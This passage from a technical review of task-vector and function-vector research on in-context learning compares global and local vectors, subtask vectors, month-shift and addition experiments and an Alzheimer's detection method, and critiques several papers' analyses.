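Injecting vectors at every arrow raises accuracy by only one to two points over injecting at the last arrow alone. With four demonstrations, average accuracy across all task types rises from 84.7% to 85.6%. In Pythia 12B, the gain on two-way tasks is always below one point. Dong and colleagues call the improvement consistent, and it is on two-way tasks, but on translation the extra vectors slightly lowered Llama 13B's accuracy with one, two or three demonstrations.

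They attribute the small gains to causal attention. In their linear model, every arrow can attend to the whole prompt, so all the arrows contribute equally. In a language model, only the last arrow can attend to all the demonstrations, and Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting demonstrations suggests that later layers rely on it most.

The experiment gives little evidence about rank because the demonstrations in the prompt already provide several input–output pairs, whether the injection covers one arrow or all of them. A better test would inject several vectors into a prompt without demonstrations, at placeholder tokens if necessary. There are other reasons to look beyond a single vector. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for task information at the individual answers in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, and Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) find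 in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that complex tasks rely on several subtask vectors.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Dong and colleagues' theory places the task vector at the arrow. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues looked for it there in small models with ordinary softmax attention and didn't find it. They trained three-layer versions of GPT-2, with hidden states of 64 numbers, on prompts generated from random linear functions. Each input x was a list of six numbers, and the output was the number y = w·x, so w defined the task.

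When a separator stood between x and y, none of four extraction methods recovered the task from the separator or the outputs. When y followed x directly, a task vector formed at the y tokens. Yang, Lin and colleagues injected this vector at a placeholder token in front of a new x. The model's mean squared error was then about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. This was still somewhat worse than its error with demonstrations.

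They suggest that a pretrained model has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and uses the arrow's position to summarise the task, whereas a small model treats it as just another position to compute with. The work on linear models suggests a further reason. Dong and colleagues found that prompts with and without arrow tokens led to the same error in these models. The vectors at the arrows became useful only when training randomly deleted tokens, because they then served as backup copies of the demonstrations. Without such deletion, a model gains little from forming them.

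Even without a separator, the vectors performed at chance when Yang, Lin and colleagues used one demonstration prompt instead of 50. The vectors also became less distinct as the team added layers, and were almost useless in eight-layer models. The team suspects that a deeper model can fit the linear function directly from the examples each time, without storing an intermediate description of the task.

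The effect of restricting attention supports this explanation. In a five-layer model with full attention, the vector faded after the first few examples. When each token could attend only to the last three, five or seven tokens, the model couldn't look back at the early examples and had to carry a summary of them forward. The vector then remained stable as the prompt grew longer, although ICL became slightly less accurate.

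Yang, Lin and colleagues then trained models to form a vector on purpose. They added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = ℓ(prediction with demonstrations) + ℓ(prediction without demonstrations, with the vector injected)

The vector in the second term is a hidden state from a layer chosen in advance. In eight-layer models, training with this term made the vector almost as accurate as demonstrations, as long as the layer wasn't too early. ICL stayed about as accurate as before and became more robust to some prompts unlike those in training, such as prompts where the rule changed partway through the demonstrations.

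The linear functions in these experiments can't test the rank limit, because a map with a single number as its output always has rank one. Another of their tasks can. Its inputs are tokens numbered from 0 to 999, and the rule is

y = (ax + b) mod 1000

where a is 1, 2 or 3 and b is 0, 1 or 2. Each of the nine possible rules has at least 500 different answers, while a rank-one map could give only two. With the added loss, one vector was nevertheless enough for the model to perform the task about as well as with demonstrations. The model had already learned all nine rules in training, so the vector only had to indicate which one to apply.

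## Tasks whose rule is spread over several demonstrations

A model sometimes has to work out a new rule from the demonstrations instead of choosing one it learned in training. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng and colleagues use strings of one to ten characters, where the right answer is 1 if the string is longer than five characters and 0 otherwise.

No single demonstration reveals this rule. Even if the model has inferred that long strings get a 1, it still has to find the cut-off, which is the length of the shortest string that gets a 1. A three-character string labelled 0 and an eight-character string labelled 1 leave five possible cut-offs, from four to eight characters. A five-character string labelled 0 and a six-character string labelled 1 would fix the cut-off at six. By comparison, "Japan is Tokyo" shows almost by itself that the task is to name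 capitals, and the model has already learned the other capitals in pretraining.

The difference affects how fast accuracy rises as demonstrations are added. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Zheng, Ma and colleagues reported that one demonstration raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy at naming capitals from 0 to 70%, and further ones added little. On string length, accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven demonstrations. They now call tasks like naming capitals "knowledge tasks" and tasks like labelling strings "categorisation tasks".

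### Global and local task vectors

In the prompt "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", the separator is the word "is". The hidden state at the final "is" is the global task vector, the same state Hendel and colleagues extract. The hidden state at each demonstration's answer token, here "0" or "1", is a local task vector. A prompt with eight demonstrations therefore has one global vector and eight local ones.

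To test the global vector, Zheng and colleagues copy it into a zero-shot prompt. Testing the local vectors takes more steps:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save the hidden states at all the answer tokens in one layer.
2. Write a dummy prompt with the same number of demonstrations, but with different inputs and random labels.
3. Run the model on the dummy prompt and, at the same layer, overwrite the state at each answer token with the saved state from the matching position.
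4. Let the remaining layers run and read the prediction at the final "is".

Random labels don't define a rule, so if the model now answers well, the information must have come from the saved states.

The table gives LLaMA 7B's accuracy in per cent, at the best layer for each method. Prompts had four demonstrations for knowledge tasks and eight for categorisation tasks, except in the last row.

| Task | Demonstrations | Global vector, one prompt | Global vector, averaged | Local vectors |
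|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 86 | 83 | 92 | 80 |
| Antonym | 86 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| Place to language | 82 | 64 | 79 | 77 |
| Person to profession | 54 | 32 | 53 | 48 |
| Person to religion | 87 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| String length, letters a and b only | 79 | 49 | 63 | 66 |
| String length, any letters | 80 | 55 | 56 | 65 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 69 | 63 | 57 | 65 |
| Point (x, y) has y ≥ x | 59 | 53 | 49 | 59 |
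| Same, 16 demonstrations | 67 | 53 | 49 | 55 |

On capitals, a global vector from one prompt did nearly as well as the demonstrations, and one averaged over many prompts did better. On string length with two letters, a single global vector scored 49%, and the local vectors closed a little over half of the gap between that score and the demonstrations' score. Not every task fits the division between the two groups, though. Religion is a knowledge task, but a single global vector scored only 49% on it, compared with 80% for the local vectors.

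An accuracy of 49% is close to chance for two labels, but it may understate how much of the rule the vector conveys, because Zheng and colleagues count every output other than 0 or 1 as wrong. They note that when the global vector failed, the model often preferred a token that wasn't a label. If that happened in a fifth of cases, the model would be right in 61% of the cases where it did give a label. The vector could then convey part of the rule without conveying which answers are allowed. Comparing only the scores of "0" and "1", as Kwon and colleagues do with permitted labels, would separate errors in applying the rule from failures to give a label.

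*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found some evidence that models recognise the set of labels separately from choosing the right one. The attention heads that recognise the set attend to the labels of the demonstrations, while those that help choose the right label attend mainly to the query. The first group overlapped more across seven datasets than the second.

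The rank-one limit can't explain the failure on categorisation, since it allows two different answers and these tasks have only two.

### Results in nine models

Averaged over the five categorisation rows, the accuracies in all nine models were as follows.

| Model | Demonstrations | Global vector, one prompt | Global vector, averaged | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 70.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
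| LLaMA 13B | 63.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 69.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 73.2 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 65.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 69.8 | 53.6 | 53.8 | 57.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 66.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.6 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 38.2 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 |

The local vectors beat a global vector from one prompt in every model. In the two newest models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the local vectors closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing (50%) and the accuracy with demonstrations. Vicuna 13B did worse than guessing even with demonstrations, so its results mean little.

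The local vectors beat an averaged global vector in only six of the nine models. The main exception is Vicuna 7B, where the averaged vector scored 80% on y ≥ x, compared with 57% for eight demonstrations in the prompt. It may have done better because averaging pools the demonstrations of many prompts. In the other models, the averaged vector scored between 49% and 63% on y ≥ x. Still, the Vicuna 7B result counts against the claim that categorisation tasks have no global vector. One vector was enough for this rule in that model, but it was difficult to obtain from a single prompt.

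Local vectors save much less computation than a global one because the dummy demonstrations stay in the prompt. If every word, label and full stop counts as one token, a string-length prompt with eight demonstrations has 34 tokens, and the model must process all of them with local patching but only two with a global vector. Caching the dummy prompt could reduce this work, but caching the real demonstrations would take the same resources and give better accuracy. Local patching is therefore more useful for studying a model than for running one, although Su and colleagues also inject vectors into demonstrations to detect Alzheimer's disease.

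### Layers and ablations

Patching local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10, and patching the global vector worked best in layers 12 to 15. For capitals, this is consistent with each demonstration's information first collecting at its answer token and then moving to the final "is". For string length, the local vectors also worked in the earlier layers, but no effective global vector appeared later.

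Zheng and colleagues also erased answer tokens by setting their hidden states to zero or to random values. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased every answer token, whereas accuracy on string length fell gradually with each erasure. This is what one would expect if every capital conveys the same task while every labelled string narrows down the cut-off a little further.

They also removed information about string length from the answer tokens by deleting ten directions found with demixed PCA, which identifies the directions in which hidden states vary with a chosen factor. Deleting them in the early layers lowered accuracy, but deleting them from about layer 13 onward had little effect. From this they draw the bolder conclusion that the local vectors by then contain an abstract version of the rule. But local patching works best in layers 6 to 10. By layer 13, the hidden state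 of the final "is" may already contain the information needed for the answer, so deleting almost anything from the answer tokens might do little harm.

Replacing all the local vectors in a prompt with their average cut LLaMA 7B's accuracy on capitals from 80% to zero but left its accuracy on two-letter strings at 66%. Zheng and colleagues infer from the usual drop in accuracy that the local vectors contain different information, which averaging destroys. But they also argue that local vectors are similar in knowledge tasks and complementary in categorisation tasks, which would predict the opposite pattern. Accuracy on capitals may have fallen because the average of the states at "Beijing" and "Tokyo" is too unlike any normal state for later layers to use.

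Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, also found that answer tokens mattered most when they moved hidden states between prompts for different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, they took states from prompts that put words in capitals and inserted them into prompts that repeated words. Replacing the states at all the answer tokens in layer 8 of 28 made the model switch to capitals 94% of the time, while replacing those at the inputs never did. But only seven of the 56 task pairs reached even 50%, and the average was 16.7%. Transfer depended heavily on the form of the output, and even adding a full stop after the capitalised word prevented it.

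Cheng and Zhang also report that replacing a single state never transferred a task, at any layer. They tried this at the last token of the demonstrations and the first token of the query, but not at the separator after the query. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Hendel and colleagues, who overwrote the state at the separator and found that the model then mostly followed the injected task despite conflicting demonstrations.

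### Selecting a rule or supplying one

One vector can be enough even for a task that isn't about facts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. A function vector from 29 attention heads raised Gemma 2 2B's zero-shot accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.5%. Disabling nine later heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy with the function vector to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB.

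The vector thus selected a pattern, and attention heads already in the model carried it out. To label strings, the model also has to get the cut-off from the demonstrations. Tasks may be better divided by whether the model already has a procedure that the vector can switch on than by "knowledge".

Small models trained from scratch show a similar difference. In one experiment from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, each sequence consisted of rolls of a die with a hidden bias. For dice from the training set, the hidden state was close to a weighted mix of those dice's vectors, with weights that tracked how probable each die was given the rolls. For new dice, the model relied instead on the frequencies of the rolls in the context, which it represented in directions nearly perpendicular to that mix. The model could handle new dice this way only after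 training on a large enough variety of dice.

### Three thousand everyday tasks

Tests on strings and capitals are narrow. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov and colleagues tested global vectors on 3,096 tasks derived from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with example inputs and outputs. The tasks include rewriting sentences, classifying topics and converting text from one form to another. A language model selected instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs and have checkable answers, and two Qwen models then wrote the examples.

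Each trial used six demonstrations, a seventh input as the pseudo sample and an eighth as the real query. Because many tasks have no single right answer, another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness. Its scores agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 50.

The vectors worked best at around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. Even at its peak, Llama's average mark for correctness stayed below 3. Marks for format were consistently higher, so the vector often led the model to give the right kind of answer without making the answer correct.

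The averages combine types of task with very different results. Scores for converting, classifying and analysing improved markedly at the best layer, while scores for editing and describing were about the same at every layer. With a vector, Llama classified "World Cup football results" as "Sports" and turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But when asked to categorise a banana, a pen and a shark, it only repeated the three words in different orders, whereas with demonstrations in the prompt it labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal.

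Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that task vectors work for single-step tasks but fail on tasks with several steps, such as sorting a list or labelling each of its items. Output length can't fully explain these failures, because the vector produced a good French translation of a full sentence.

### Separate vectors for subtasks

To find out where the missing information is, they gave the model a prompt with seven demonstrations and asked it to turn descriptions of cars into a fixed JSON format with entries for colour, city and model. They compared a single vector at the arrow with a separate vector for each step of the output. For example, when the model was about to write the colour of the new car, they replaced its state in layer 15 with the state that had preceded the colour in the last demonstration.

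The table gives the average probability of the right next token over 100 cars.

| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect on any of these tokens, while the vectors for individual steps had a large effect. The best evidence for a vector specific to a subtask is the rise from 0.02 to 0.61 for the colour itself, because the colours vary between demonstrations. A state that came before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "gray" for a gray car, so it must have encoded the task of giving the colour. The result for the word "color" is weaker evidence because that word is the same in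 every demonstration, and the copied state might only hold the word.

### When the vector appears and how far it reaches

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues searched more systematically for the positions where a usable vector exists. Their prompts alternate between lines that start with "Q:" and lines that start with "A:". They copied the hidden state at each of these letters and colons, and at the line break between them, to the corresponding position in a zero-shot prompt.

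In Gemma 3, only the state at the colon after "A" reliably made the model perform the task. States at the other tokens gave almost zero accuracy on most tasks, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Yet a linear classifier could use the state at any of these tokens to identify, almost without error, which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Differences in vocabulary may have helped, since prompts about animals use different words from prompts about capitals, but the classifier also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. The task can therefore be identified from most of the prompt, but a state that makes the model perform it appears mainly just before an answer.

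This doesn't contradict the work on local vectors, because Li and colleagues didn't test the demonstrations' answer tokens, and Zheng and colleagues put their local vectors back into a prompt of the original length, where later tokens could still combine them.

Like string length, the two counting tasks on which Gemma 3's vectors fell below half of ICL accuracy require the model to keep a running total as it reads, such as the number of fruits in a list. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not compress this process into one state, or that the injected state may not be able to restart it.

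They also tested how much of a long answer one vector covers. When the task was to repeat one operation, such as giving the antonyms of three words, or to rearrange a list, the vector sometimes covered the whole answer. When the answer combined unrelated tasks, such as an antonym, a capital and a French translation, the vector covered only the first part, and accuracy on the later parts collapsed in all the models.

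The vectors for those later parts formed at the commas. The team copied the state at a comma in a prompt with eight demonstrations to the matching comma in a zero-shot answer. The Gemma 3 models then got the next part right 30 to 46% of the time, and Qwen3 did so 20 to 29% of the time. Copying the state from the colon to the comma instead gave at most 0.4% accuracy. Each comma's vector covered only one part, since accuracy on later parts stayed below 2%.

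This agrees with the experiment on cars, and it suggests injecting a new vector at the start of each subtask. Accuracy at the commas was still lower than when the model performed each subtask separately, so Li and colleagues think the colon and the comma may each hold part of what the model needs.

### How the demonstrations add up

If each demonstration contributes its own information, the question is whether a single vector can combine the contributions without losing any. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this for function vectors. They blocked attention so that the final separator could read only the query and one demonstration, and extracted a function vector vᵢ under this restriction. After doing this for all n demonstrations, they fitted

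v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt. The weights wᵢ depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for all prompts of a task, which makes a good fit harder to achieve.

In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between v and the weighted sum was at least 0.925 on every task, and injecting the sum recovered most of the accuracy obtained by injecting v. Vectors from the wrong prompts of the same task still reached a cosine of about 0.80 to 0.85. Much of each vᵢ is therefore common to all demonstrations of a task, and a smaller part is specific to its own demonstration.

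The weights are far from equal when some demonstrations are ambiguous. In a prompt about past tenses, "let → let" could also mean the task is to copy the word, whereas "make → made" is clear. The table compares the fitted weights for ordinary prompts with those for prompts where only the second and fourth demonstrations are clear.

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
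| Ordinary demonstrations | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Only 2nd and 4th clear | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Clarity can't be the only reason for the second position's high weight, since the weight is high in both rows. But the combined weight of the second and fourth demonstrations rises from about half of the total to about three-quarters.

To focus well on the clear demonstrations, the model needs to compare them with the others. In prompts with three clear demonstrations out of ten, the function-vector heads gave the clear ones 32% of their attention when the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, close to the 30% of an equal split. With normal attention, they gave them 61%. This shift in attention noticeably improved the function vector in 146 of 180 settings with unclear demonstrations, while changes in what the heads copied from each demonstration did so in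 only 56.

For averaging, the consequences depend on what one averages. Suppose vᵢₘ is the contribution of the i-th demonstration in prompt m. The average function vector over M prompts is then approximately

(1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢₘ = Σᵢ wᵢv̄ᵢ

where v̄ᵢ is the average contribution from position i. The weights survive, and the parts specific to individual demonstrations tend to cancel. This supports the usual practice of averaging vectors from complete prompts.

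Averaging over demonstrations that the model has read separately is riskier, because the model cannot compare them and an ambiguous pair such as "let → let" gets as much weight as "make → made". This loses little if all the demonstrations are clear, but if most are ambiguous, it dilutes the few that identify the task. Implicit In-Context Learning builds its vectors this way, although it then fits their strengths on labelled examples.

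This doesn't settle whether averaging works for rules like the one about string length. Wang and colleagues tested short mappings such as capitals, sports and translations, where one clear demonstration is enough. In categorisation, the part specific to each demonstration locates the cut-off, so cancelling it could remove the rule. But a sum can keep that information. For example, adding up the inputs labelled 1 and subtracting those labelled 0 gives a simple linear classifier, with a boundary that no single example contains. Applying the same decomposition to prompts about string length would show whether language models do something similar.

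## Fine-grained tasks

Moving a month forward by three places and moving it forward by four are nearly the same task, and their prompts look similar. A vector that encoded only "answer with a nearby month" would sometimes be right on either task, so a rise in average accuracy doesn't show that a vector encodes the exact rule. This problem is most serious for fine-grained tasks, where only subtle features of the input distinguish the classes or outputs.

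### Month-shifting vectors

The 2026 LessWrong post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* studies tasks that move a month forward by k places around the calendar, for k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, "March" becomes "June" and "November" becomes "February". The researchers extracted one function vector per shift from Llama 3.2 3B by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, as Todd and colleagues did. They injected each vector into prompts that contained only a query.

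The researchers repeated the extraction with six sets of months: all 12, a set of nine, and four sets of six or four consecutive months. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts from a small set repeated the same few months. They had intended the small sets as controls for a different question, whether the 12 vectors lie on a circle, as a model's representations of the months do. They found no circle, but there was also a problem with the controls.

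Three common checks revealed no problem with the vectors from any set. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model's accuracy on every shift was well above the zero-shot accuracy of 0.08. Extracting a vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, gave almost the same result, with cosine similarities of about 0.98 or more. Injecting even the worst set of vectors raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26, averaged over all the shifts.

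The researchers then found that many answers were a month next to the query, whatever the shift. They measured this with a margin, the share of correct answers minus the share that were neighbours of the query. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the query itself or one of its neighbours. A margin of +1 means the vector always produces the correct shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour.

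| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

In the last row, 95% of the answers were neighbours of the query, so only about 1% were right. The vectors from all 12 months had a margin of +0.35, which means they gave the right month between 35% and 68% of the time.

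When the query was one of the months from September to December, the vectors from that set still produced a neighbouring month every time, so unfamiliar queries don't explain the failure. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model applied the shift just as well to months that the demonstrations had left out, so it had inferred the exact shift, which the vector did not preserve.

The researchers conclude that these vectors ignore k completely, but their own accuracy figure rules that out. For a query x, each of the 12 months is the right answer for exactly one shift. If the vectors for all 12 shifts led to the same probabilities p, their average accuracy would be

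(1/12) Σₖ p(x + k) = 1/12 ≈ 0.08

or less, if the model sometimes answered with something other than a month. The measured 0.26 is three times as high. It is about what one would get if the vectors for 0, 1 and 11 worked and the other nine always produced a neighbour, since 3/12 = 0.25. So the vectors probably do distinguish "same month", "next month" and "previous month", and fail to distinguish a shift of three from a shift of four.

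The vectors may convey a little more than that. The wrong answers in the worst set were split almost evenly between the month before the query and the month after it. If shifts of two to five mostly gave the month after and shifts of seven to ten mostly gave the month before, the vectors would still convey which direction around the calendar is shorter. Sorting the answers by the shift, k, would show whether this is the case.

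The stability check missed the problem because the 12 vectors shared a large component, which made up 80 to 95% of them, and the size of the shift was encoded as a small correction to it. For example, if the second entry encodes the shift, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) encode opposite shifts but have a cosine of 0.98.

### The role of diversity

The researchers attribute the bad vectors to the small number of distinct months in each prompt. The margin falls steadily as that number falls, but accuracy with demonstrations first rises, from 0.38 with all 12 months to 0.83 with six, then drops with four. Choosing the set with the highest accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one with bad vectors. The researchers suggest that when a prompt has only three distinct inputs, the familiar tasks "next item" and "previous item" are close alternatives to the intended one.

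The correlation is striking, but unlike the other two sets, the four bad ones are also runs of consecutive months. Testing a set of six alternate months (January, March, May and so on) would separate the two explanations.

Averaging may also be a cause. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations, so averaging over the same four months should leave traces of those months in the vector. I doubt this is the main cause, because such traces would pull the answers towards particular months, but the actual answers varied with the query.

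The researchers also tried to fix the bad vectors by injecting them at other layers and strengths, but none of the 672 settings gave a positive margin. Copying the hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues do, also gave a negative margin for every set, including the one with all 12 months. However, the sweep didn't change which attention heads went into the vector, and that choice can determine whether a vector carries an exact number.

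### Addition vectors that keep the exact number

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a very similar family of tasks. Each prompt to Llama 3 8B Instruct has five demonstrations that add the same number k to an input, with k from 1 to 30 and inputs from 1 to 100. As with the months, the tasks differ only in k.

They replaced the usual scoring of individual heads with a joint search. Write āⱼ(k) for the average output of head j on prompts that add k. The function vector is a weighted sum

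v(k) = Σⱼ cⱼ āⱼ(k)

with each weight cⱼ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent chooses the weights for all 1,024 heads together, to make the model add correctly on zero-shot prompts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This left 33 heads with substantial weights. The table shows accuracy when the outputs of the chosen heads are simply added up, as in the original method.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
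|---|---|
| Five demonstrations in the prompt | 0.87 |
| Vector from the 33 heads found by joint search | 0.85 |
| Vector from the top 33 heads by average indirect effect | 0.31 |
| Vector from the top ten heads by average indirect effect | 0.05 |

One vector can therefore carry an exact number with almost no loss. Choosing heads the standard way would have led to the opposite conclusion, even though the two groups of 33 heads have 13 in common.

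The search uses correct answers, so it could have supplied some values of k, but not the five that Hu and colleagues kept out of it. On those five, the weighted vector reached 0.87, against 0.92 with demonstrations. The search had fixed only the weights, so k itself had to come from the average outputs on prompts with demonstrations.

Three of the 33 heads convey most of the information about k, and the rest seem to convey mainly that the answer is a number. In each of the three, the useful part of the output occupies six of its 128 dimensions. Four track the last digit of k, and two track its overall size. A vector that kept only the two size dimensions would convey a coarse rule such as "add about twenty".

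These results also show that low input diversity within each prompt isn't enough by itself to destroy a rule. A prompt with five demonstrations has at most five distinct inputs, about as many as the prompts from the six-month sets, yet the addition vectors kept the exact k. But the prompts for each sum drew on a hundred different inputs in total, while the month prompts reused the same six. Diversity across the averaged prompts may therefore matter more than diversity within each one. This is only a guess, because the tasks, models and head selection all differ, but extracting the month vectors again with jointly chosen heads would be an easy way to test it.

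Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, also found that a small subspace of the hidden state encodes the specific part of a task. They tested factual relations in Llama 3 8B and corrupted the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer pointed consistently to one relation. Copying 68 to 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions from an intact prompt restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the remaining dimensions restored none. Copying the same subspace from a prompt about another relation shifted the answers to that relation. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

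Factual relations are further apart than "add three" and "add four", so we learn less about fine distinctions from this experiment than from the one on addition. It does help explain why a vector can look correct when it isn't. The few dimensions that specify the task may barely affect measures that cover all 4,096 entries, such as cosine similarity.

The month experiment suggests a better check, which is to identify the most likely substitute for the intended task and count how often the vector produces each task's answer on queries where the two answers differ. This requires no further runs of the model. Estimating the rate expected by chance takes more care. The researchers' estimates from random vectors and from real vectors with shuffled shifts agreed on most tests but differed by a factor of 100 or more on three. Shuffled vectors are probably the safer choice because they keep the large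 component shared by all the shifts.

### Detecting Alzheimer's disease

Su and colleagues chose the task of telling from a transcript whether a speaker has Alzheimer's disease. Unlike the tasks with months and sums, this one has no exact rule that a researcher can write down. All the speakers describe the same drawing, the "Cookie Theft" picture, in which a boy on a tipping stool reaches for a cookie jar while the sink overflows. Patients and healthy people mention mostly the same objects. The signs of illness are subtler, such as hesitations, a wrong word ("ladder" for "stool") or a list of objects without the events that connect them.

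The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every demonstration came from the 108 training transcripts of ADReSS, a dataset balanced between patients and healthy speakers. The tests used 48 other ADReSS transcripts, 42 from the Lu collection and 549 from the Pitt collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with four pairs of demonstrations, each from one patient and one healthy speaker. I have added the accuracy of always choosing the larger class.

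| Method | ADReSS test | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the larger class | 50.0 | 64.3 | 55.7 |
| Random demonstrations in the prompt | 70.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Similar demonstrations in the prompt | 71.0 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Additive injection | 56.9 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Replacement injection | 62.9 | 63.6 | 60.3 |
| Contrasting demonstrations, no injection | 77.3 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| Full method of Su and colleagues (DA4ICL) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 79.4 |

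Both conventional forms of injection did worse than leaving random demonstrations in the prompt. On the Lu and Pitt datasets, additive injection did worse than ignoring the transcripts.

Su and colleagues blame the design of task vectors, arguing that relying on one position, one layer and one arbitrary pseudo sample discards the fine-grained cues that the model has gathered at the individual demonstrations. They also argue that adding a task vector to the hidden state, or replacing the state with it, changes the state's direction, which can distort its meaning.

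The diagnosis may be right, but these baselines can't establish it. The paper's appendix describes the method as using an intermediate layer, but the experiments extract and inject at the final layer. The paper reports no tests of other layers, and its figure relating the effect to layer and position is a sketch that doesn't plot measured results.

Replacement at the final layer makes the model answer for the pseudo sample instead of the query, which would be right half the time on the balanced ADReSS test. The reported accuracy of 62.9% is clearly higher, so some information about the query must have reached the answer in another way. Perhaps the model often names the class only after its first token, when its hidden state is no longer replaced.

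Additive injection in this study mixes the two states equally, so at the final layer it roughly averages the model's zero-shot scores for the real query with its scores for the pseudo sample. The resulting accuracy is 56.9%, about the same as the zero-shot accuracy of 57.7%. Injection at the last layer can work when the vector depends on the query, as Kwon and colleagues showed with their linear map, but a vector from a random pseudo sample does not.

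### Injecting into the demonstrations

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose strengthening the demonstrations and leaving the query's arrow unchanged. Before the injection, their method selects eight demonstrations for each query, one from a patient and one from a healthy speaker for each of four criteria: most similar to the query, least similar, closest in length and furthest in length.

1. For each demonstration, choose eight more by the same criteria and put them in front of its transcript, followed by an arrow.
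2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state at the last arrow in every layer. The demonstration serves as its own pseudo sample.
3. Write the real prompt, with the eight original demonstrations and the query.
4. At the arrow of each demonstration, combine the model's state with the saved one, in every layer.
5. Let the query's arrow read the modified demonstrations through attention.

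Local task vectors are also located inside the demonstrations, but at the answer tokens, and Dong and colleagues had already overwritten the hidden states at the demonstrations' arrows in a single layer. This method is new in using all 32 layers and in combining the two states by projection.

Let h be the state at a demonstration's arrow, v the saved state for the same layer, and r the typical length of hidden states there. The method first gives v the typical length and then projects it onto h:

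v̄ = r v / ‖v‖

p = (v̄·h / ‖h‖²) h

h′ = h + γp

The strength γ is 1 in the first eight and last eight layers and 0.2 in between. (The original formula has a tiny extra constant to prevent division by zero.) The projection p is a multiple of h, so the three lines reduce to

h′ = (1 + γ (r/‖h‖) cos θ) h

where θ is the angle between v and h. The injection makes h longer or shorter and does nothing else.

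For example, let h = (3, 4), r = 5 and γ = 1. The vectors (5, 0) and (−1.4, 4.8) point in very different directions, but both have a cosine of 0.6 with h, so injecting either one turns h into (4.8, 6.4). In each layer, the injection reduces the 4,096 numbers in v to one. Across 32 layers and eight demonstrations, it passes on 256 numbers.

Su and colleagues consider it an advantage that projection preserves the direction of h. But this also means that task information in v can reach the model only through one number, the factor that scales h. Because Llama rescales hidden states, their length has no immediate effect on the next layer's input.

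The effect must come later, because the longer the state is, the less the following layers' additions change its direction. Each injection adds γr cos θ to the length, so with cos θ = 0.9 and a constant r, the first eight layers would add 7.2 typical lengths. The arrow's state would then keep much of its early direction. Partly freezing the demonstrations this way might well help on some tasks, but it is a different mechanism from conveying a fine-grained rule in a vector.

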